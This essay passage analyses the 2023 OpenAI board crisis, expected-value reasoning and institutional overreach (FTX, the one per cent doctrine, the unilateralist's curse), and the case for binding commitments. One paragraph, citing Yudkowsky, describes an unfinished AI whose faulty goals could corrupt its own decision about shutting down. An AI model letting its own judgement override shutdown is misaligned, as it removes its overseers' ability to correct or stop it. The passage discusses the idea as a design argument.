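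The threat was credible because the employees had somewhere to go. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he had offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and anyone who left with them, according to California Insider. Microsoft had also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, partly as computing power, and used that investment to press for Altman's return.

Altman returned under a new board of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board.

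WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee the upheaval that followed. They acted quickly, without warning important parties, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a weak criticism, since a board can dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to.

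OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), and Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the affair. Toner and McCauley responded to the summary with a joint statement saying they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (Techlife News, *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman*, 2024).

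### Did fear of extinction drive the decision?

Many people assumed at the time that reasoning about existential risk had led the board to act. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) quotes Vinod Khosla, an early investor, who blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about extinction from AI. Toner had ties to the movement. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder in the same movement. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the adjustment for unreliable estimates, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

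There is better evidence for this theory than Toner's acquaintances. According to press reports, an employee asked Sutskever on the day of the dismissal whether it was a coup. He rejected the word and said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. But a month earlier, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. So the two directors who did most to start the process were not allies on safety.

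The memo is strong evidence against the theory. Sutskever wrote it privately to persuade people who supposedly feared extinction, before anyone had a public position to defend. Yet the passages that came up in his deposition are about lying, rivalry between executives and retaliation against Murati. Safety comes up only in the allegation that Altman misled a colleague about a safety review. Murati, who supplied most of the evidence, testified that her criticism was "completely management related".

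Toner's explanation has also stayed much the same. In December 2023 she said the decision was about trust and the board's ability to supervise the company, and the directors did not want to slow OpenAI's work. In her 2026 testimony she said the removal had no single cause and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley cited lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders.

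All these witnesses have a stake in how the firing is explained. Toner and McCauley would look worse if they had nearly destroyed a company over a theory. The new board would find it awkward to admit that its predecessors thought the products were dangerous. But the old directors and the new board both described a loss of trust, though they disagreed about almost everything else. If Toner and McCauley had acted because of a specific danger, they would have had a good reason to say so when the WilmerHale summary denied it.

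The mission still helps explain why a loss of trust was enough for the board to remove Altman. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on leaders keeping the board informed. A director who thinks a product could cause a catastrophe has more reason than most to worry about a chief executive who misreports safety reviews. That worry is different from a calculation that Altman's departure would reduce the risk of extinction, which none of the directors has described making.

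### "Consistent with the mission"

Catastrophic stakes came up plainly in one exchange, after the dismissal. At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and said this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, even more directly than this, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

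Accounts of what Toner meant differ. The New York Times version, as summarised by Futurism, makes the strongest claim, that she thought destroying the company would serve the mission better than keeping Altman in charge. Toner's own version is that destroying OpenAI might be consistent with the mission, which comes before the company. She has also said a company lawyer told the directors that they would breach their fiduciary duties if they did not resign at once and the company fell apart. According to Robison, she called this intimidation. Futurism quotes her as saying the lawyer had claimed it would be "illegal for us not to resign immediately".

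Toner's answer was legally sound, since a nonprofit's directors may give up a valuable business for the sake of its purpose. They could not properly have equated the company's survival with the mission. A board that did would also have to give in whenever enough employees threatened to leave, so her answer makes some sense as a bargaining position, whether or not she intended it as one.

Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which OpenAI's collapse would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely 'No'" for him. The arithmetic of the six-month delay gives a rough test of that answer. Assuming for illustration that OpenAI was worth $100 billion, its collapse would have had to cut the risk of extinction by about one in a million to offset the loss.

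But OpenAI's collapse would not have ended its research. More than 90% of its staff were threatening to move to Microsoft, which already supplied the computers. Much of the $100 billion and most of the risk would have moved with them. The main loss would have been the nonprofit's control, since Microsoft is an ordinary corporation with no duty to put humanity ahead of its stockholders. The move might have delayed the research by some months, and that delay could have had some value. Even so, the collapse could easily have increased the danger, because it would have removed the one board with a legal duty to the mission.

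The exchange is poor evidence about why the board acted. If WilmerHale was right that the directors did not foresee the upheaval, they cannot have dismissed Altman believing it was worth sacrificing the company. Toner said their aim was to make OpenAI stronger. The question of letting the company fail came up only when other people threatened to cause its failure.

### The call with Anthropic

That weekend the board also considered a merger with its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered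 the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

Toner denies this. In a post reproduced in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, she says she was not the person who made the call happen, and disputes that directors other than Sutskever supported a merger. The article also says that Sutskever identified her as suggesting the merger, but the transcript does not go that far. Sutskever was under oath, unlike Toner, but he was describing other people's attitudes two years later. According to 97.9 WEVE, he confirmed at the 2026 trial that the board had met Anthropic about a proposal, so the dispute is mainly about who wanted a merger.

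The extinction theory would predict merger talks with a lab known for its interest in safety, but a board that had just lost its chief executive and was about to lose its staff might also explore such a merger. The talks began after the dismissal and ended quickly because of practical obstacles, which suggests that nobody had planned them.

### What the directors could not control

The board had every formal power it needed, but it did not control the researchers, Microsoft computers or further investment that the company could not operate without. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

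The directors also misjudged the people they did not control. Sutskever worked with the employees every day, but had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". Toner and McCauley visited the office mainly for board meetings, and not always for those. Sutskever said that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced in board matters. But it would not have taken unusual foresight to ask beforehand what would happen if Microsoft offered every employee a job.

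The board weakened its position by not explaining the dismissal publicly, because employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation with no details. The source of the "loss of trust" was still unexplained when Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024). A full explanation in November would have pointed to Murati, who was then running the company and whose screenshots filled the memo. The board's silence may have protected her, but it also let her oppose the dismissal without explaining her own part in it. Toner later said that Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that the outcome depended on her.

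Murati testified that Altman created chaos and sometimes deceived her, but that she wanted him to remain chief executive. She also said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her fear of "the company completely blowing up". These views are compatible, since a person can think a manager is bad and still think removing him overnight is worse.

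### Would a better process have changed the result?

Murati is the best reason to think so, because she had the evidence and shared many of the complaints but objected to how the board had acted. If the directors had secured her public support before the vote, or found another successor whom the staff respected, employees would have had an alternative to Altman. A list of specific incidents, such as the misreported safety approvals, might have persuaded some of the people who signed the letter. Microsoft might have been less eager to hire the whole staff if the board had warned it about the problem.

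The directors could also have hired a law firm first and put Altman on leave while it investigated. WilmerHale's review took three months, but a shorter one could still have included interviews with Kwon and the other employees named in the memo, and given Altman a chance to respond. The board would then have had something to publish if the accusations had been supported, and would have avoided a serious mistake if they had not.

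However, most of these steps would have warned Altman, and the board's majority was fragile. Sutskever had recently supported asking Toner to leave. If a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the vote would have been three to three. Anthropic's founders had already tried the open approach. According to Willison's account, before leaving OpenAI they asked the board to remove Altman, without success. Sutskever's fear that the discussions would disappear was therefore reasonable, even if it led him to skip checks he could have made discreetly.

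Better evidence also would not have changed who supplied the company's computers, or the fact that many employees held equity and stood to gain from its success. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, though he testified that he was not worried about losing it that weekend. Murati knew more about the complaints than almost anyone and still wanted Altman to stay, so employees who learned what she knew might have reached the same conclusion.

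A better process would probably have strengthened the board's position, but it would not have guaranteed that Altman stayed out. The most likely gain was a negotiated outcome, such as his return under closer supervision. The board got a little of this anyway. Altman was off the board for nearly four months, and OpenAI then adopted a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and a committee on its mission. Murati testified that her problems with him continued after he came back.

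The episode shows that a board with clear legal authority can lose within days to people who have none. We cannot infer from it how often this happens, because successful dismissals attract much less attention and few companies depend so heavily on researchers whom a rival would hire immediately. We also learn little from it about expected-value reasoning, which the directors do not appear to have used when they voted. Nor do we know how employees would respond if a board dismissed their leader over a documented danger, because OpenAI's directors never told employees of one.

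## How does this reasoning lead to overreach?

Some people have defended drastic steps by citing expected value, though OpenAI's directors did not do so in 2023. Overreach is unusual action that is unjustified given the evidence, the actor's authority or the foreseeable side effects. Even a director who sincerely wants to prevent extinction can overreach by making ordinary mistakes in the expected-value calculation, and very high stakes make those mistakes more dangerous.

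### When one number outweighs the rest

Suppose a board can get its six-month delay only by falsely telling investors that the product has a technical fault. The directors expect the lie to cost $3 billion in lawsuits and lost business, which in ordinary business would be enough to rule it out. But the delay has a net expected benefit of $94 billion, so lying to get it still has a net expected benefit of $91 billion. If the directors count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the lie could cost the world's entire annual output and still have a positive expected value.

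These directors may still value honesty, but they weigh the harm of lying against the expected benefit, and a large enough benefit outweighs any finite harm. The same applies to breaking a contract or a law. A director could instead exclude dishonest options from the board's consideration, but would then have to explain what to do if a lie were certain to save 8 billion people, a case in which most people would lie.

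The board's case is different because the $3 billion is fairly predictable, while the $94 billion depends on an estimate that nobody can check. One of the earlier adjustments for unreliable estimates reduced the $94 billion to about $100 million, which is less than the $3 billion the lie would cost.

### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the hedge fund Alameda Research, took expected-value reasoning further than most people would. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the second Earth was a real addition and not a planet humanity would have settled anyway. He also wondered how anyone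 could know the odds. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble himself into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

After n bets,

expected value = (0.51 × 2)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ times the starting value

chance of having anything left = 0.51ⁿ

After ten bets, the expected value has risen by 22%, and the chance that anything survives is 0.12%, or about one in 840. If anything does survive, there are 1,024 Earths. After 100 bets, the expected value has grown more than sevenfold, and the chance of survival is less than one in 10²⁹.

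The arithmetic is correct, and the bets have the same structure as the devil's offers at the deathbed, so a fanatic can consistently accept them. Their expected value is also very sensitive to errors in the estimated odds. If the true chance of winning is 49% instead of 51%, ten bets lower the expected value by 18%, and the player has still almost certainly destroyed everything. An institution that accepts such bets also makes them on behalf of people who never agreed to them.

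### Did this thinking contribute to the FTX fraud?

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after Alameda had taken billions of dollars in customer deposits. DL News puts the thefts at $8 billion from customers and $3 billion from lenders and investors. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

The best evidence that Bankman-Fried's philosophy contributed to the fraud comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated him. She testified that he thought only maximising utility mattered, and that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit that framework (Weiss, 2023, *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*). His views slowly changed hers. She said that when she joined Alameda, she would not have believed that she would later take customers' money or send lenders false balance sheets. According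 to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he had her send a lender the seventh of her alternative balance sheets, which showed Alameda's liabilities as about $10 billion instead of $15 billion. Ellison had pleaded guilty, so she had a reason to present herself as someone he had led astray.

At Sam Bankman-Fried's sentencing, his lawyer said that he made decisions "with math in his head" and without malice. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that the prosecutor replied that he would commit fraud again if he "thought the mathematics would justify it". Judge Kaplan shared this worry. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), he described Bankman-Fried as "betting on expected value" and weighing the risk of getting caught against large gains.

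But any calculating thief weighs the risk of getting caught, and Kaplan did not think the motive was altruistic. Fortune (2024) reports that Kaplan pointed instead to Bankman-Fried's wish for political influence, in pursuit of which he had donated over $93 million. Bankman-Fried did not offer a philosophical defence either. White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that he maintained at the hearing that the money was still there, and that his mistake was declaring bankruptcy and giving up control. Kaplan found that he had lied under oath about when he knew that Alameda was spending customers' deposits, so his own account of his reasoning would be weak evidence.

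Ellison's testimony supports the conclusion that Bankman-Fried's contempt for rules against lying and stealing removed a barrier to the fraud, whatever he wanted the money for. It does not show that he took the deposits because of an expected-value calculation, and many people have stolen from customers without any such theory. Some of the gambles he reportedly favored were not good bets even by expected-value reasoning. In the Inquirer's account of Ellison's testimony, he would happily flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails and make it twice as good on heads. If the coin is fair, that bet has an expected gain of zero.

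### Power and sincere self-deception

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people are especially bad at judging actions that would give them power. Evolution may have shaped them to believe sincerely that they are acting for the good of the group, while other instincts lead them to profit once they have acted. Alignment Forum's *Ethical injunction* explains how this could have happened. Abusing power helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people who seemed likely to abuse it had trouble getting it, and the surest way to seem honest is to believe in one's own honesty. If this is right, a director can learn little by examining her own motives, because her good intentions are real.

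The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the practical point depends only on the familiar observation that people judge in their own favour. The point applies more strongly to some unusual actions than to others. A director who wants to replace the chief executive and run the company herself should distrust her estimate more than a director who wants to let the company fail, because the second director would lose her position along with everyone else.

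Yudkowsky's remedy is the ethical injunction, a rule against doing something even when it seems right, such as robbing a bank to give the money to a good cause. In *Ethical Injunctions* he develops the idea from a problem in AI design. An unfinished AI may have faulty goals that would lead it to do something terrible. If it uses the same goals to decide whether to shut down, the fault can corrupt that decision too, so the shutdown has to be automatic. Similarly, a person with doubtful judgement cannot safely use that judgement to decide when to make an exception to the rule.

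Suppose a director becomes convinced on ten occasions that deceiving her colleagues would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. She is right three times. The other seven times, the deception raises the risk by the same amount. If she always acts on her conviction, she raises the total risk by four in a million, which an injunction against deception would have prevented. If the stakes were higher and she were right equally often, the net harm would be larger.

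If she were right seven times out of ten, the injunction would do as much harm as it does good in the first case. So the argument depends on how often such convictions are correct, and nobody has measured this. The argument is most plausible for rules against deception and seizing power, where people have strong reasons to fool themselves. It gives much less support to a general rule against unusual action. The rules a fallible person needs also may not match existing law and custom, some of which protect people who already hold power.

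### Costs missing from the calculation

Boards can estimate lost revenue from their accounts, but they have no such figures for the precedent an action sets, the retaliation it provokes or the credibility they lose by it. These effects are easy to leave out of the calculation, and leaving them out treats them as zero.

LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* illustrates the problem with a priest who hears confessions. Someone planning a murder will confess only if he expects the priest to keep it secret. A priest who reports him may save a life, but if priests generally did this, would-be murderers would stop confessing and priests would have nothing to report. Similarly, an employee at an AI company may tell a director about a dangerous test result because the director has promised not to reveal the source. If the director breaks that promise for humanity's sake, the disclosure may be useful, but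 she may receive no more warnings.

These harms can be large even compared with extinction, because they can affect the risk of extinction themselves. In the earlier example, the lie about the technical fault secures a delay that lowers the risk by one in a million. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the lie is discovered, and that regulators would then ignore later warnings from the company that would have lowered the risk by five in a million. The expected loss is 1.5 in a million, which is more than the delay gains, so the lie makes extinction more likely however many future lives the directors count.

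The collapse of FTX harmed the causes Bankman-Fried said he cared about. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had called him the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. It had also held him up as an example, but withdrew its endorsement in November 2022. A calculation of the good that FTX's money could do should have included the chance of losing both the money and the trust of people who had relied on it.

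### The one per cent doctrine

In November 2001, intelligence officials told US Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the 11 September attacks. According to *The One Percent Doctrine*, by the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...".

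Treating a small probability as a certainty abandons expected-value reasoning, though it may sound like an extreme form of it. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and a military response would certainly prevent it but would kill 5,000. If the attack has a 1% probability, the response saves 1,000 lives in expectation and kills 5,000 people. Someone who treats the attack as certain counts 100,000 lives saved and orders the response. For the six-month delay, the same mistake would turn 8,000 expected lives into 8 billion.

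Nobody could apply the doctrine consistently. If there is a 1% chance that a delay prevents a catastrophe and a 1% chance that it causes one, a board would have to treat both as certain. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that the Bush administration obviously did not respond to every 1% threat this way. Officials had to choose which threats to treat as certain, with no basis in the doctrine for choosing.

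The Iraq war is the usual example of the doctrine's effects. Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books in 2008, says the attempt to avert a possible threat from Iraqi weapons led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths. But he thinks few officials who sincerely believed Iraq might have such weapons would have put the chance as low as 1%. They might have said one in five, or one in three. If so, the war's advocates erred mainly by neglecting the harm the response itself would do, rather than by giving too much weight to a tiny probability.

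Stern and Wiener make a similar diagnosis in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006), pointing out that any action against one risk creates others. They recommend that, before intervening, governments assess all the risks an intervention would raise or lower, as the White House already required for environmental rules, and have experts review the assessment. They also expect precautionary interventions against terrorism to be larger and more expensive, leaving less money for other uses.

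### The unilateralist's curse

Overreach can also happen when everyone is careful and unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants ravaged large areas of farmland.

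Suppose five people independently judge an action whose true value is −1. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person wrongly favours the action if their error exceeds +1.

chance that one person errs = 16%

chance that at least one of five errs = 1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%

chance that three or more of five err = 3%

Suppose five institutions are considering a harmful action, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. If any of them can act alone, at least one probably will. If they need a majority vote, they almost certainly won't act. A single board can make a similar error, known as the optimizer's curse. When it picks the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one it has overestimated.

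Requiring all five to agree creates the reverse problem, because any one of them can mistakenly block a good action. If the action's true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly blocks it, but only a 3% chance that a majority wrongly rejects it. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. An AI company that requires approval from its management, its board and a safety committee before a release makes harmful releases less likely, but also lets more people block a good one.

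These figures assume that people's errors are independent, but people who read the same reports and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. This table gives the chance that five people take the harmful action, depending on how much of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source.

| Shared part of the error | Anyone can act alone | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 3% |
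| Half | 41% | 11% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make voting less useful. Five directors who get all their information from one memo are no more reliable than one director who has read it. OpenAI's independent directors were partly in this position in 2023, though they had some evidence of their own.

A board that decides by majority already has some protection against the unilateralist's curse. The danger is greater when a single director leaks a document, or when several companies face the same choice separately. If each of five AI companies can release a dangerous capability, and each decides for itself, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. The unilateral action in that case is the release, so the curse is a reason to delay. A director who raises the curse only against proposals to halt is applying it selectively.

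Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their information, defer to a vote or an existing institution, or require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, four people who can't communicate do best if each acts only when they estimate the action's value to be above 1, instead of above 0. The chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 then falls from about 50% to 9%. An action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

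A vote among those able to take an action may leave out the sceptics, because people who thought the action was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to take it. For example, a vote among the developers of the most advanced AI models would exclude everyone who had decided not to build them, as well as nearly all the people the decision affects.

Some historical evidence favors acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the general case for acting alone, and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. People may have been so deferential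 to authority that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. We may also remember the successes better than the failures.

### Naive and sophisticated consequentialism

A consequentialist holds that only consequences make an action right or wrong. A naive consequentialist adds up the visible consequences of each action and picks the action with the best total. A sophisticated consequentialist also asks which habits, rules and ways of deciding have the best consequences, given that people make mistakes. Yudkowsky's case for injunctions is sophisticated in this sense. He rejects certain actions because people who allow themselves exceptions do more harm than people who don't.

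A sophisticated consequentialist can therefore say that nothing above counts against expected-value reasoning. Lost trust, retaliation, self-deception and the unilateralist's curse all belong in the calculation, and a board that overreaches has calculated badly. In theory, this is correct. Followers of the one per cent doctrine refused to use expected-value reasoning, so the doctrine is not an objection to it. In the example of the lie, including lost credibility was enough to reverse the answer.

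In practice, the same person has to estimate the harms missing from the calculation and decide whether to act. Someone who wants to act can give a low estimate of the harm from lost trust as easily as a high estimate of the benefit of the delay, and no colleague could prove either estimate wrong. People who follow a rule only because it usually works are also tempted to make an exception when the stakes are highest, which is when they most need the rule. This is a reason to consider making a binding commitment in advance.

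Bankman-Fried understood the value of simple rules when it came to eating meat. He told Cowen that he had struggled for six months to cut down by deciding at each meal, and succeeded only when he stopped eating meat altogether. He had no objection in principle to meat from happy animals, but found it too much work to judge every case. This is sophisticated consequentialism applied to food, but if Ellison's testimony is accurate, he did not apply it to lying and stealing.

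The reply also requires an honest account of what happens if the board does nothing. If a product is dangerous, launching it can also damage trust, provoke retaliation and set a bad precedent. Directors who gain money or status from a launch have the same reason to distrust their judgement as directors who would gain power by stopping one.

### Which mistake is more common?

The available evidence suggests that ordinary institutions more often fail to act than act needlessly. Boards fire only about 3% of chief executives a year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) can explain this low rate only by assuming that the average board behaves as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. In his model, most of this apparent cost reflects entrenchment, meaning that boards protect chief executives whom shareholders would rather dismiss. He estimates that ending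 entrenchment would raise shareholder value by 3%. But this is an inference from a model, and some job security may be worthwhile if it attracts better candidates.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 public health and environmental cases in which critics accused regulators of acting against a risk that was not real. They confirmed only four as false alarms: the 1976 US swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a blight of American corn. About a third of the 88 were real risks. In another third the science was unsettled, and most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, or cases where the critics had defined the risk too narrowly. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments ignored.

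The definition of a false alarm is strict, because it requires strong scientific evidence that the suspected risk did not exist. If every unsettled case were a false alarm, the total would be over 30. The sample also comes from critics' complaints rather than from all regulations, so it can't show how often regulators err. Even so, people who wanted to prove that regulators overreact had a strong incentive to find good examples, and they found few. In the swine flu case, the government's response to a false alarm led to some deaths.

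Neither study provides much evidence about directors who already believe that their votes could affect human survival. They may be more likely than an ordinary board to do too much and less likely to do too little, but nobody has counted how often they make either mistake. The best-known cases, such as FTX and Iraq, are well known because they went badly. Counting would be hard because a delay that prevented a catastrophe can look the same in the record as one that was never needed.

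## When is it rational to bind oneself in advance?

Directors who expect to reason badly in a crisis can settle some questions while they are still calm. Philosophers call this precommitment, a step taken now to restrict one's later choices. In the usual example, from Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied.

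The political theorist Jon Elster built much of the modern theory on this story. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) sets out his definition: people commit themselves when they act now to reduce their later options, and when this is easier than making the right choice unaided at the time. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* describes several ways to do this. You can remove an option, make it more expensive (as a retirement fund does by penalising withdrawals), delay access to it, or avoid finding out that it exists.

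A board can't easily bind itself alone. If the directors resolve in January never to release a model without an outside review, the same majority can repeal the resolution in June. They need someone else's cooperation, such as stockholders who must approve any change to the certificate of incorporation, or a customer who can sue for breach of contract.

### Why give up options?

Ulysses ties himself up because he expects his judgement to fail. In Verbeek's modern version, he is walking home to have dinner with Penelope and will pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He knows that when he gets there he will sincerely prefer the bar. Verbeek thinks Ulysses should decide now to go home, because he has reason to trust his present judgement more than his later one. Foreseeing a change of mind is not enough to justify binding oneself. An 11-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting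 may expect to feel differently at 16, but he has no reason to think his older self will be wrong.

Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Homer's crew can tell easily because they know what the song does to people. Suppose instead that a board agrees in January not to halt any product without a two-month review, and in June a test result frightens one director into wanting an immediate halt. She may be panicking, or she may have learned something important. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that a plan should resist reconsideration until new information arrives. But this director has new information, and her colleagues disagree about how much it matters.

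Precommitment can also influence an opponent. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that being reliably and visibly rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells an example from Derek Parfit. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe, but will probably shoot them all anyway to get rid of witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and he tells the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best move is to leave before the police arrive. An AI company could use a milder form of this method by promising to pause whenever its main rival does. The rival would then know that it could pause without losing its position.

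A third use of binding yourself is to reassure people whose cooperation you need. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed why even a government with good aims and full information can benefit from this. People act on what they expect the government to do, and a government that always does what is best at the moment gives them the wrong expectations. Economists had previously seen little point in governments binding themselves because, as *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts, a government free to choose seemed always able to adopt whatever policy a good rule would have required.

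Suppose it is best for nobody to build houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams. A government that rules out dams in advance would keep the flood plain empty. If people instead expect it to do what is best at the time, they build houses and it builds the dams. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

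Kydland and Prescott's main example was inflation. In their model,

unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

where λ is a positive constant, so only unexpected inflation creates jobs. To put invented numbers on it, let λ be 0.5, and suppose society counts each percentage point of unemployment as a loss of 8 and inflation of x% as a loss of x². Whatever people expect, the government then does best by choosing 2% inflation. If they expected zero, unemployment falls by a point and society gains 8 − 4 = 4. But people can work this out, so they expect 2%, unemployment stays at its natural rate, and society loses 4 for nothing. A government that had tied itself to zero inflation would have avoided the loss.

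A board that says it would halt a dangerous product, but hasn't bound itself to, has the same problem as a government that says it won't protect houses built on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they expect the government to give in once the houses exist. Investors likewise expect the directors to find a halt too expensive once $50 billion has been spent on data centres, so they spend the money, which makes a halt too expensive.

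In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) distinguishes strategic from non-strategic precommitment, and a board has to know which it is making. It can keep a rule against its own panic private, but a rule meant to influence a rival or reassure investors works only if they know about it and believe it. Kydland and Prescott therefore preferred simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one.

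### Binding oneself to act, or not to act

A company can make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. Several AI companies have promised to pause if a model shows certain dangerous abilities. Such a promise guards against the temptation to continue under financial and competitive pressure to launch. A company can also bind itself not to take drastic steps without a set procedure, such as an independent investigation, a notice period or a two-thirds vote. Such a rule would have slowed OpenAI's board in November 2023.

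Commitments to act and procedural limits correct opposite mistakes, so an argument for one is often an argument against the other. The evidence that boards seldom dismiss chief executives and that governments often ignore real warnings supports commitments to act. The biases that make people overrate their own drastic plans support procedural limits. A board that adopts limits in response to the FTX case may become even slower to act on a real danger.

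### A hundred alarms

The choice between a rule and discretion depends on how often each leads to mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. As an invented example, suppose a board will receive 100 alarms over the years, of which 10 are real. If the directors use their discretion, they miss 2 real alarms and act on 20 false ones. If a rule requires strong evidence before any halt, they miss 4 real alarms and act on 3 false ones. If they commit to halting at the first danger sign, they miss 1 real alarm and act on 40 false ones.

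Let the loss from acting on a false alarm be 1, and let M be the loss from missing a real one minus the loss from acting on it.

| Policy | Real alarms missed | False alarms acted on | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 20 | 2M + 20 |
| Strict rule against acting | 4 | 3 | 4M + 3 |
| Commitment to halt | 1 | 40 | M + 40 |

The strict rule is better than discretion if

4M + 3 < 2M + 20, which means M < 8.5

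The rule prevents 17 needless halts but adds 2 misses, so it is better than discretion only if a miss does less than 8.5 times as much harm as a needless halt. If a miss is 5 times as harmful, the total harm, measured in needless halts, is 23 under the rule and 30 under discretion. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, the total is 403 under the rule and 220 under discretion.

A large M counts against a strict rule, which is a problem for anyone who wants to restrain directors because the stakes are so high. They fear what a director might do if she believes that human survival depends on her vote, but if survival really may depend on it, M is very large. By the same arithmetic, the commitment to halt is better than discretion when M is above 20, so extreme stakes strengthen the case for binding the board to act.

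The strict rule can still be better if nearly all alarms are false. With the same error rates, the rule raises the share of real alarms missed from 20% to 40%. Whether it is better overall depends on M, the loss from a missed alarm divided by the loss from a needless halt. If 1 alarm in 100 is real, the rule is better for any M below about 94, and if 1 in 1,000 is real, for any M below about 940. For extinction, real alarms would have to be far rarer. If a missed alarm meant the certain death of 8 billion people, valued at $13 million each, and a needless halt cost $10 billion, M would be about 10 million. The rule would then be better only if fewer than about one alarm in 11 million were real.

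A binding rule can also be better than discretion, whatever the stakes, if it prevents needless halts without adding misses. A requirement to get a second opinion within a day might stop most needless halts without letting any more real dangers through. The strict rule is also better if the directors' judgement is worse than the example assumes. If bias would lead them to miss 4 real alarms anyway, the rule adds no misses and prevents 17 needless halts.

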